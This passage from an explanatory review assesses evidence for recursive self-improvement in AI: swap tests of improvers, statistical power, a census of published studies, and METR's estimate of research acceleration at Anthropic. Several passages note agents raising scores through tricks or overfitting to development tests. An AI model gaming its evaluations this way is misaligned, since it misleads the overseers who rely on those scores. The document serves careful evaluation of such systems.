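An early example is STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its improver is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is also code, STOP can apply it to its own source. STOP judges each new improver by how well that improver improves other programs.

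Zelikman and colleagues gave the original and the self-improved improver the same tasks and the same initial solution. With GPT-4, the self-improved version did better on held-out tasks, but with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it did worse. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that they considered their system, STOP, less than full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changed.

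Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI system gives the clearest positive result. In each period, called a term, a scheduling agent chooses the order of three operations: creating training data, editing the harness and training the model. It can also trigger a rewrite of the instructions each operation uses to diagnose failures. After the term, a separate meta agent reads the record of what worked and revises the scheduling agent's instructions.

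In the first term, MetaRSI raised the average score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 10.9 points on four benchmarks of coding, science and mathematics. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the resulting system. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with equal budgets and the same sealed tests. Averaged over five runs, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The updated improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

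This is good evidence of a better improver, but only from one starting system. The updated improver had lessons from the term that produced that system, so it may have learned what this model needed. A swap test on a different model would show how general the advantage is. The equal budgets also exclude the resources used to revise the improver, which Tan and colleagues record separately. Because the target model fills every role in its own loop, both copies presumably used the same newly trained model as the proposer. The 2.3-point difference would then measure the effect of the better instructions, but not any gain from a better model proposing the changes.

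*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes two other systems with similar tests. SpecRSI trains its improver on records of completed searches. Starting from the same released system, the updated improver gained 6.9 points and the original gained 5.7, although some of its experiments used unequal training resources. MASS uses one model to design, run and judge teams of agents. When the same base model ran designs from both generations, the newer generation's designs won 64% of comparisons. But each generation had used its own model to run and judge designs during the search, so the newer one may have benefited from better feedback as well as better ideas.

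The third swap test is the ignition test of AIDE² by Srikanth and colleagues. They started six runs from AIDE₄₇, the agent accepted at step 47 of the main run. AIDE₄₇ proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the human-built agent did in the other three. After 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 with the human-built agent. The average came close to its final level after about 20 steps with AIDE₄₇ and about 40 with the human-built agent. Srikanth and colleagues considered both differences inconclusive because results varied too much between runs. The loops also used these grades to select rewrites, so the grades are not an audit.

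The test compares AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent that drove the original loop, so it helps show whether a discovered agent should take over. It is a poor measure of how much the loop improved its agents as improvers, because AIDE₄₇ descends from the much simpler AIDE₀. AIDE₄₇ could be far better than AIDE₀ at rewriting research agents and still only tie with an agent that engineers had developed for two years. Running AIDE₀ in the outer loop would measure that improvement, and the difference might be large enough to detect with fewer runs.

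### A robot agent that rewrites its own method

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) tests one system against Zhou and colleagues' levels for robots. A fixed language model controls a simulated arm that moves objects on a table, with at most 14 model requests per task. The same model also acts as the proposer, which reads failed episodes and rewrites the rules and facts in the arm's harness. The proposer follows a "method text" on how to analyse failures and write rules. This text is the part of the improver that can improve, because an outer loop can rewrite it.

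In the first attempt, the outer loop promoted none of its three rewrites. They filled the method with instructions for operating this particular arm, such as how high to hover, and those instructions belonged in the harness. Yang and Xu then added a rule that the method must apply to any robot. In the second attempt, the outer loop promoted a new method that groups failures by the kind of request they waste and fixes the largest group first.

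The promotion shows how misleading a small comparison can be. Harnesses made with the new method passed 112 of 144 validation episodes, while those made with the original method passed 83. But in the first attempt, harnesses made with an almost identically worded original method had passed 117.

For a proper check, Yang and Xu ran each method three more times from the same starting harness. The table gives the number of episodes passed, out of 99, on two sets of new kinds of tasks. The starting harness passed 42 on the first set and 33 on the second.

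| Run | Original method, first set | New method, first set | Original method, second set | New method, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 79 | 33 | 81 |
| 2 | 82 | 84 | 72 | 75 |
| 3 | 42 | 66 | 33 | 58 |

In total, the new method's harnesses passed 63 more episodes on the first set and 76 more on the second, mostly because the new method was more reliable. The original method's one successful run did about as well as the new method's runs, but its other two kept the starting harness because the system rejected every proposal.

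With so few runs, the difference could still be luck. Three of the six scores can be assigned to the new method in 20 ways. On the first set, three of those assignments give a total at least as high as the new method's actual total, so p = 3/20 = 0.15. On the second set, p = 0.10. Even if the new method had the three highest scores, p could not have been lower than 0.05.

Yang and Xu conclude that the robot agent reached L3, improvement across tasks with an unchanged improver. For L4, where the improver also changes, they report one promoted step whose advantage remains unresolved. Their standard is stricter than Zhou and colleagues' rule, which below L5 requires only that the final system beat the first. The agent seems to qualify for L4 under that rule, since it changed its own method and the resulting harnesses beat the starting one on new tasks.

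They do not claim L5, which requires a verified gain from the improver. One criterion they fixed in advance was that the new method's harnesses must have no more unsafe episodes than the original's. The new method failed this criterion, since the arm touched the table in two of its episodes and in none of the original's. This does not show that the new method is more dangerous, because two of the original method's runs kept a harness that often ran out of requests and so attempted fewer grasps. All seven unsafe episodes on new tasks across the study involved a part of the gripper 12 mm below the point that the robot's tools report, so the system could not measure the hazard it needed to avoid.

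### Evolving improvers against frozen ones

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same coding agent to fix bugs and to edit itself, so a change that makes the agent better at fixing bugs may also make it better at editing itself. In one experiment, its developers had the original agent make every edit. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, gains tapered off quickly in that run but continued when improved agents edited themselves.

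This supports letting the improver change, at least in coding, but the same benchmark was used to select the changes and to measure the gains. The result may also not extend beyond coding, since there is no reason to expect an agent that got better at writing poetry to get better at rewriting its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to other kinds of work. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can rewrite both. The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences accepted papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of 100 iterations each.

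| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Evolving meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The evolving version was significantly better than the frozen one on both tasks. But the gap in paper review is less impressive than it looks, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and in the typical frozen run the meta agent never fixed this. If about half the papers were accepted, random guesses in the right format would have scored around 0.5. This problem mostly doesn't affect the robot result, because the frozen meta agent did make progress there.

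The frozen meta agent was deliberately simple, which made it easy to beat. The last row of the table gives a harder comparison, with a system in which people had adapted the fixed part of the improver to each task. The hyperagents had higher medians than that system, but the differences were not significant. So letting the improver change may have replaced some human engineering without surpassing it.

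Zhang and colleagues also tried to show that better improvers remain better on new tasks. They had hyperagents from the earlier runs improve an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed for 50 iterations. The median gain was zero for the original hyperagent and 0.630 for the transferred ones.

This experiment changed two things at once, because each transferred hyperagent included both a task agent and a meta agent. A task agent with a ready-made procedure for judging papers could be easier to turn into a good grader, whichever meta agent worked on it. Measuring each gain from its own starting point does not remove the problem, as systems A and B showed. Chen and colleagues therefore do not count the experiment as a swap test. Their review covered papers available in mid-October 2026, before the November version of *Hyperagents* reported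 a further experiment that separates the two agents and attributes nearly all the benefit to the transferred meta agent. That largely answers the objection, though the original meta agent is still a weak baseline because it usually failed to fix the output format in the further experiment too.

The effect was smaller for VERSE, a system whose improver can revise its own prompts, tools and notes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* reports that VERSE solved 41.05% of held-out software tasks, compared with 39.20% with a fixed improver. Each figure comes from a single run. When VERSE revised itself without running code to check its edits, none of the resulting harnesses beat the initial one on validation tasks.

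### Does a better agent make a better improver?

Many loops avoid testing improvers directly and assume that an agent with a higher benchmark score will also make better changes. The developers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine examined this assumption by comparing agents' scores with the later success of their descendants, the versions that came from editing them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives the correlations:

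| Predictor of how well an agent's descendants do | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own benchmark score | 0.27 to 0.44 | 7% to 19% |
| Pooled score of the agent's descendants | 0.63 to 0.78 | 40% to 61% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. An agent's own score predicted its lineage's performance poorly. This may be partly due to noise, since agents with similar scores are hard to rank on a limited set of tasks. But an agent can also gain points through changes that make its code harder to edit, or through a trick that helps with fixing bugs but not with redesigning an agent. This weakens the argument that AIDE²'s agents must have become better improvers because they became better at research tasks.

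The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses which agent to edit next by the pooled score of each agent's descendants. With the same starting agent and 800 evaluations, its best agent solved 56.7% of 60 software tasks, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. This two-task difference comes from single runs, so the correlations are better evidence than the final scores.

The pooled score is useful for guiding a search, but it cannot replace a swap test. An agent's descendants inherit its code as well as its skill at editing, so they may do well because their ancestor was easy to improve, even if it was an ordinary improver.

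### Acquired knowledge or a better procedure

Even after a swap test, researchers may not know what made the later improver better. Suppose the coding agent's improver has rewritten its own code and also kept notes on which past edits worked. Researchers can separate the effects of the code and the notes by testing the old and new code, each with and without the notes, from the same starting agent. The table shows hypothetical gains in the number of audit bugs fixed.

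| Improver's code | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 7 |
| Rewritten | 5 | 8 |

The swap test compares the later improver's gain of 8 with the original's gain of 4. Without its notes, the later improver's gain falls to 5, so the notes account for three of the four extra bugs. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* calls removing the notes a frozen-knowledge control. A fixed-improver control, such as the one in *Hyperagents*, shows that revising the improver helped, but not which knowledge led to the useful revision.

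Notes can make an improver better, but a test of this has to use new failures, because the notes may contain the answers to old ones. HARBOR, a system that designs training for simulated robots, took four hours to design a reward for stacking three cubes, but only 30 minutes in a later run that used its accumulated experience. The task was the same, so that experience may have included much of the solution. Removing a database of past plans from AURA, which writes training plans for robots, reduced the share of its plans that ran at all from 99% to 38%. But the database also contained human feedback, so the drop does not measure what AURA had learned by itself.

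*Predict Before You Modify* includes a more direct control. Its agent predicts the result of each change to itself and updates the predictor as results come in. When researchers froze the predictor on coding tasks, the measured difference was small and consistent with no effect.

Acquired knowledge can also make an agent worse. MC-EvoBench, a set of Minecraft tests, compares agents that carry over related experience with agents that have no experience, unrelated experience or shuffled experience. Over five runs, related experience reduced one agent's success rate in reaching the stone-tool stage from 15% to 5%. Shuffled experience is a useful control because it keeps the amount of text the same but removes any lessons in it.

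### Testing for compounding

To show compounding, researchers have to repeat the swap test with successive improvers and find that the gains grow.

Suppose researchers save four successive improvers and run each on copies of the same coding agent. The table shows two possible outcomes, again with invented numbers.

| Improver | Gain, case 1 | Advance on previous improver | Gain, case 2 | Advance on previous improver |
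|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ₀ | 5 | – | 5 | – |
| Φ₁ | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Φ₂ | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Φ₃ | 11 | 3 | 11 | 1 |

Every improver beats its predecessor in both cases, but the gains compound only in the first. Even in the first case, the gain per unit of computing would fall if each new improver took ten times as much computing to produce as the last.

The starting system needs plenty of room to improve. If it already fixes 90 of 100 bugs, no improver can add more than ten, and the gains will flatten even if the improvers keep getting better. Harder tasks or a weaker starting system would avoid this, but with a very weak one, improvers may score well just by fixing formatting errors.

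Chen and colleagues list two studies that come close to this design. Ishibashi and colleagues applied the data generators from three successive rounds to the same seed model. The other study applied the meta agents from five rounds to the same initial task agent. Both results favoured the proposed process, but neither study states that the budgets were equal.

Tan and colleagues describe MetaRSI's five-term results as compounding. After five terms, the version with a changing improver had gained 26.2 points, while the version without meta-updates had gained 20.7. The gap widened every term, from 2.3 points in the second to 5.5 in the fifth.

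However, that cumulative gap would widen even if the better improver's advantage were shrinking, as long as it stayed ahead each term. Its lead within a single term fell from 2.3 points in term 2 to 0.7 in term 5, when it gained 1.4 points and the other gained 0.7. The improver may still have been getting better despite this decline, because it was working on a stronger system with less left to fix. The two improvers started from the same point only in term 2. To test for compounding, Tan and colleagues would have to run the saved improver from every term on a copy of the same system.

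## What would refute a claim, and how many published claims have been tested?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. Mao and Zou (2026), in *Pre-Registered Genesis Accounting for Recursive Self-Improvement*, call claims of recursive self-improvement easy to make and hard to falsify. An early version of their system, which looks for formulas in physics data, ran for 139 iterations and appeared to make progress, but none of its changes were grounded in real data.

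### Writing a claim that can fail

The claim "Our coding agent improves itself" is almost impossible to refute, because a rise in any score on any set of tasks would support it. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) advises researchers to write down a testable hypothesis and choose one main measure before running any experiments. A refutable version of the coding agent claim would specify six things (the numbers are invented).

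| Part of the claim | Example | Risk if researchers leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The model, harness and improver, with no human edits during the run | The loop gets credit for engineers' repairs |
| Tasks | 500 new bugs from projects the loop has not used | Researchers report whichever benchmark went up |
| Budget | $2 per bug for each agent, $5,000 for each run of the loop | The final agent wins by spending more |
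| Number of rounds | Ten | Researchers stop after a lucky round |
| Target quantity | The average audited gain from the first agent to the last, across runs | The best run passes for a typical one |
| Smallest effect of interest | 3 percentage points | No result can count as a failure |

The last row matters because every experiment has some error. An experiment can rule out a gain of 3 points, but none can rule out a tiny gain.

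Pre-registration means recording these choices before the results exist. Yang and Xu did this for their second attempt to improve a robot agent's method, although they used their own time-stamped code repository instead of a public registry. They also decided in advance that successes, failures and unsafe episodes would all count, and that they would rerun an episode only if the infrastructure had failed. Without such a rule, researchers can dismiss an unwelcome failure as a glitch.

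A rule fixed in advance doesn't help if the system cannot fail the test. Mao and Zou's system gets credit for inventing a formula only if the formula fits held-out data almost perfectly and no standard formula in its library does. Under this rule, one formula got no credit because it fitted better than the standard ones but not well enough. In the first hydrogen test, however, the researchers had calculated the input data from a known physical law, and the system then recovered that law. They found the mistake and repeated the test with independent labels. The formula still fitted, and it predicted two unseen energy levels to about one part in a million. But they had also chosen the hydrogen data knowing the textbook answer. When a mechanical procedure chose the datasets, the system found no formula that met the standard in 34 attempts.

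*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent recorded a hypothesis, the results that would refute it and a budget before each change to its own checking tools. Each cycle allowed only one hypothesis, so the agent could not replace a failed one with another. Of seven cycles, four led to accepted changes, one failed and stayed on the record, and two found nothing worth changing, which does not show that no improvements were left. The experiment had no common score, and one person designed the rules, ran the cycles and approved the changes.

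### Why no experiment can refute an eventual take-off

The claim about the coding agent can be refuted because it covers one loop and ten rounds. No finite run could refute the claim that self-improvement will *eventually* take off, because a later run, a larger model or a better idea might still succeed.

A model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows why even a clear plateau would not settle the question. Progress gets harder as capability x approaches a limit X. In a simple version, improvements amplify one another while

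g × (X − x) / β > 1

where g is the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, and β controls how quickly progress gets harder. Suppose g/β is 0.5 and the limit is 10. Growth then amplifies until capability reaches 8, after which it fades. If a new architecture raises the limit to 20, growth amplifies again until capability reaches 18. Someone who saw only the first slowdown could not tell whether it was permanent. Fast growth at a capability of 5 would be equally poor evidence that growth would continue.

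Evidence can still make take-off more or less likely. Chen, Wang and Qu describe theoretical work that treats runaway growth as a testable property and derives conditions under which physical limits would rule it out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham, lists quantities that AI companies could measure and publish to show whether the feedback is getting stronger. A forecast with a date and a threshold, such as "AI research per unit of compute will double by the end of 2028", is also falsifiable. If it failed, take-off in general would not be refuted, but anyone who had relied on that forecast would have to revise their expectations.

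### Refuted and inconclusive results

Suppose researchers claim that the coding loop raises audited scores by at least 3 points on average. They run it several times and calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range of average gains reasonably compatible with the results.

| Interval for the average gain, in points | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | Supported |
| 1 to 2 | Refuted, although the agent did improve |
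| −2 to 1 | Refuted, with no clear evidence of any gain |
| −1 to 7 | Inconclusive |

People often mistake an inconclusive result for a refutation. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, point out that a non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good, since noise may have hidden a real one. They also give an example of the opposite mistake, in which one learning algorithm appeared significantly better than another after five runs each (p = 0.031), although the two in fact performed equally well.

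The ignition test of AIDE² was inconclusive. Chen and colleagues count the claim as tested with an uncertain result, which is more informative than no test.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. With two groups of independent runs, called arms, the usual approximation is

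runs per arm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the arms' averages divided by the standard deviation between runs. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per arm. Detecting a difference half as large takes about 63, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

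The formula is a normal approximation that treats the standard deviation as known, but researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs. Allowing for this with Student's t distribution raises the requirements only slightly, to 17 and 64 runs, but the correction is large for very small experiments. With three runs per arm, the smallest detectable difference is 2.3 standard deviations under the normal approximation and about 3.1 under the t distribution.

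Suppose the coding loop's final scores have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, and each run costs $5,000. The table uses the t distribution.

| Runs per arm | Difference detected with 80% power | Cost of both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 points | $30,000 |
| 17 | 4 points | $170,000 |
| 64 | 2 points | $640,000 |

If the true difference were 4 points, an experiment with three runs per arm would detect it only about 16% of the time.

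Adding audit tasks does not solve this problem. Krishnamachari gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and treats them as a million independent observations. Similarly, auditing three runs of the coding loop on 1,000 bugs each gives three observations of the loop, not 3,000. Auditing more bugs measures each finished agent more precisely but doesn't show how much a fourth run might differ. Krishnamachari suggests ten runs as a practical minimum and considers 30 comfortable.

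In a swap test, researchers can reduce the number of runs needed by giving both improvers copies of the same starting systems and analysing the difference for each pair. This helps if much of the variation comes from the starting systems, but not if it comes from luck during the search.

### A census of published claims

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 records. After removing surveys, theoretical papers and others that did not run and evaluate a loop of their own, they had 114 studies left. In 90 of these, the term describes the study's own loop or system, and in the other 24 it appears only as motivation.

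The census records whether each study reports a given test, whatever the result. The table's last column comes from a random sample that people checked more closely. That sample includes some of the 24 studies.

| What the study reports | 90 studies that use the label | Human-coded sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| An audit on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audits across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
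| Two or more audited runs of the full loop | 22% | 14% |
| A rival with a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| A null control | 19% | 28% |
| Claims broader than the tests | 30% | 55% |

If partial or unclear separation from the development tasks is enough, the share of the 90 studies that evaluate their product rises to 90%. Most of the increase comes from 14 studies that also used the evaluation tasks for selection and eight that do not explain the separation. Far fewer studies report repeated runs of the loop, since 73% report only one run or do not give the number.

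The evidence is weakest for claims about improvers. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, and the proposed method did better in 22 of them. But only four (15%) report a swap test with a matched budget: STOP, MetaRSI, MASS and Sivia, a system that learns to draw. The later improver did better in three of the four, and STOP's results were mixed. Three more studies used the same starting system without stating equal budgets, seven compared evolving and frozen improvers, nine made other comparisons and three made none. AIDE² tested for a better improver but is not among the 26 because it does not claim one.

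Claims of accumulation have better support. Of the 45 studies that make one, 27 report audits across rounds or checkpoints. *The Trinity* (2026), for example, describes a system of agents that handle text, images and other data. The system's average score on unseen benchmarks rose from 42.1 to 64.1 over four iterations. The first iteration accounted for 15.6 of the 22 points, so the gains accumulated but did not grow.

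Only one of the 90 studies reports that its loop failed to deliver the intended improvement, and six report mixed results. This probably reflects which experiments people publish more than how often loops work. In 24 of the 114 studies, an audit did not fully confirm development gains from the study's own experiments, though some of those gains came from a rival method or a rejected version. There may be more such cases, because 64 of the 90 studies do not report scores in a form that would reveal them.

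### How reliable the census is

An AI assistant first read every paper and proposed an answer to each question, citing the supporting passage. A person then coded 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 answers. A third reader, who did not know which answer came from whom, sided with the person in 174 cases and with the assistant in three. The assistant was therefore right about 81% of the time.

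Chen and colleagues corrected the sample and revised their rules for the remaining studies, but nobody individually checked most of the other answers. The errors seem to make the studies look better than they are. In the human-coded sample, fewer studies kept their audit tasks separate and more made claims broader than their tests, so the figure of 60% is probably too high. The sample is small, though, and its figure of 41% has a 95% interval from 26% to 59%.

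The figure of four in 26 is more reliable because an independent person also coded every comparison of improvers. Even so, that person's coding of the type of comparison matched the original for only 81% of the studies.

Searching by label also misses similar work under other names, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*. As a check, Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known works that another survey had selected, 18 of them outside the search. A quarter reported two or more audited runs. Of the eight that claimed a better improver, only STOP had a swap test with a matched budget. The problem therefore does not seem to come from the label, although a selected set of 20 cannot show how common it is elsewhere. The census also necessarily omits unpublished tests by AI companies or other researchers.

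The field is changing quickly, with 106 of the 173 records appearing after August 2026. Among the 90 studies, 66% of those posted from September onwards kept their audit tasks separate, compared with 46% of earlier ones, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

### Record scores in A-Evolve-Training

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trained a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public logic-puzzle contest. In each of four rounds, eight AI agents tried different training recipes, always starting from the same base model and code. Another agent then used their results to rewrite the search policy, which told the next eight what to try. No person intervened during the campaign, which took several weeks.

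| Round | Development score | Contest leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds. In round 3, the development score jumped by 0.09 while the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. The agents had concentrated on equation puzzles, the weakest area, and raised the score there from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. When a later recipe gave these puzzles less weight, their development score fell but the leaderboard score did not. The system then stopped pursuing higher development scores and looked for changes that might lower them but raise the leaderboard score. It finished eighth of about 4,000 entries, 0.01 behind the best human entry.

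The system used the leaderboard score to guide its search, so the leaderboard result is not an audit. There was also only one campaign, so the last gain of 0.01 could be noise. The search policy kept a list of training settings that had worked. Later agents may have done better because they inherited those settings, so the scores don't show that the policy became better at finding improvements. To test that, researchers would have to give an early and a late policy the same settings and compare what each found next.

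Shi and colleagues claim only that an autonomous system can carry out this stage of training from start to finish, which they regard as a minimum for calling any system recursively self-improving. They do not treat the result as evidence that recursive self-improvement is solved or close to it. Chen, Wang and Qu call this system the closest published one to "closing the loop", the stage at which AI agents design and train their successors. That is a reasonable judgement about the system's autonomy, but it is not evidence of recursion.

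### What a study should report

The reporting standard proposed by Chen and colleagues sets out what to report for each of their five claims.

| Claim | Always report | Report when it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim | Its scope; the tasks and graders for development and audit; how researchers chose the reported version; numbers of candidates and runs; cost | Changes to the evaluator, with scores on a fixed reference; human repairs |
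| Better product | First and final systems on unused tasks; how the audit grader relates to the loop's judge | A rival with a matched budget, if the loop gets the credit; a null control or a noise-aware acceptance rule, if there were many candidates |
| Accumulation | Audit and development scores at rounds chosen in advance | The number of rounds the claim covers |
| Repeatability | Audited results of at least two full runs; their spread; the quantity they estimate | The number of runs needed for the stated precision |
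| Better improver | A swap test with equal budgets; the size and uncertainty of the difference | An evolving-versus-frozen comparison as further support |
| Compounding | Repeated swap tests; the quantity that grows; total cost | – |

The standard would be stronger if it also required researchers to specify a smallest effect of interest. Without one, they could meet every requirement in the table and still call any result above zero a success.

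The main objection is cost. Shi and colleagues explain that researchers can cheaply repeat a small training run until the noise averages out, but each repeat with a 30-billion-parameter model is another full training run. Few groups could afford 17 campaigns of several weeks, let alone 17 per arm.

A swap test can be cheaper than a full rerun because it can start from a saved system and last for one round. If each of the coding loop's ten rounds costs $500, then 17 one-round tests in each of two arms cost $17,000, a tenth of the price of full runs. The result would apply only to that starting system and that round.

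When even this is too expensive, researchers can limit the claim to the single run they have. For example, they can claim that "in this run, the final agent fixed at least 3 percentage points more new bugs than the first." An audit can still refute that claim without a second run. A company that wants to use the finished agent loses little from the narrower claim. But a laboratory deciding whether to run the loop again needs to know how much the results vary between runs, which a single run cannot show.

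## Do AI companies' reports of faster research meet the conditions?

Researchers can't copy and rerun a frontier AI company as they can a published improvement loop, because the company's staff, computers and models all change at the same time. The evidence from companies therefore mostly covers how fast their models improve and how much of the work AI does.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. On 5 November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about the company that develops Claude. The assessment took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half METR staff working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic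 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
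| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's published estimate was about 1.7, and Globaia attributes the difference between this and 1.9 mainly to METR's inclusion of newer, unreleased models.

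METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Together, the two estimates imply a smaller effect than the headline suggests. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). This calculation, which is not METR's, leaves out the help AI already gave before October 2025, so AI's total effect could be larger.

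A faster pace can also have other causes. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score across all companies began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. A new training method is a simpler explanation for the speedup than AI systems doing research.

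### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to withhold confidential details that might help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports significant uncertainty among its own researchers and Anthropic's.

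METR is an outside evaluator, but the redactions prevent other outsiders from fully checking its work. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR as having close ties to the industry and calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic". METR took no payment for it, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies and receives free computing credits from the major AI companies. The redactions are a bigger limitation than the funding, because readers would have to trust even a disinterested evaluator's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

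Under the conditions that researchers have proposed, the assessment supports the claims that Anthropic's newer models are better and that gains have been arriving faster, but it does not establish that the system making the improvements has become better at making them. The newer models were built with more compute, by different staff, from stronger predecessors and after another year of human discoveries. With its guess of 80%, METR tried to separate the effects of these differences by judgement, which is reasonable when no experiment exists but much weaker than a comparison from a common starting point.

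### The companies' own figures

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites this figure and another from Anthropic, that AI now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. Both figures measure automation, but a company could automate most of its coding and still produce better models at the same rate as before if coding had never been the bottleneck.

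Anthropic has also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on research. If a line of code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025, every economic model Kwa considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree.

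How much extra code increases research output depends on how much research relies on coding. Suppose output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power s, where s is the importance of coding, and everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8ˢ, which is about 1.5 if s is 0.2, 2 if s is one third, and about 2.8 if s is one half. If the new code uses twice as many lines to do the same work, the useful increase is only fourfold, and output at s = one half rises by a factor of 2 instead of 2.8.

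Staff surveys have similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines a reported fourfold productivity gain from one Claude model. Taken literally, this gain would mean that the model helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes this as very unlikely. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

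Ginns and colleagues cite OpenAI's elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher over five months of 2026. This measures how much AI the company uses, but is only weak evidence of how much the company gains from using it.

| Evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| METR: benchmark scores rising 1.9 times as fast | Better models, with gains arriving faster | Fixed compute, a frozen comparison, a common starting point, public evidence |
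| Anthropic: Claude writes over 80% of merged code | Automation of coding | A measure of research results, and all the above |
| Anthropic: AI leads 26% of AI research and development | Automation of research | The same |
| OpenAI: elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher | More use of AI | Any measure of results |

### A swap test inside a company

A company could test for a better improver directly, on a small scale, by giving an earlier and a later AI research system the same model to improve. One version would work like this:

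1. The company saves its AI research system from a year ago and its current one, each with its models, tools and notes.
2. It chooses a small language model, with its training code and data, as the common starting point.
3. Each system gets a copy, the same number of processor-hours for experiments and the same budget for running the AI. If people take part, the company assigns them at random.
4. After a month, an outside evaluator trains a model with each version of the code and measures how much compute it needs to reach a fixed score on hidden tests.
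5. The company repeats the whole test with fresh copies.

Suppose the older system's changes reduce the compute needed by 10% and the newer system's changes reduce it by 18%. The newer system would be better at making improvements from that starting point, regardless of how the company's total spending changed that year.

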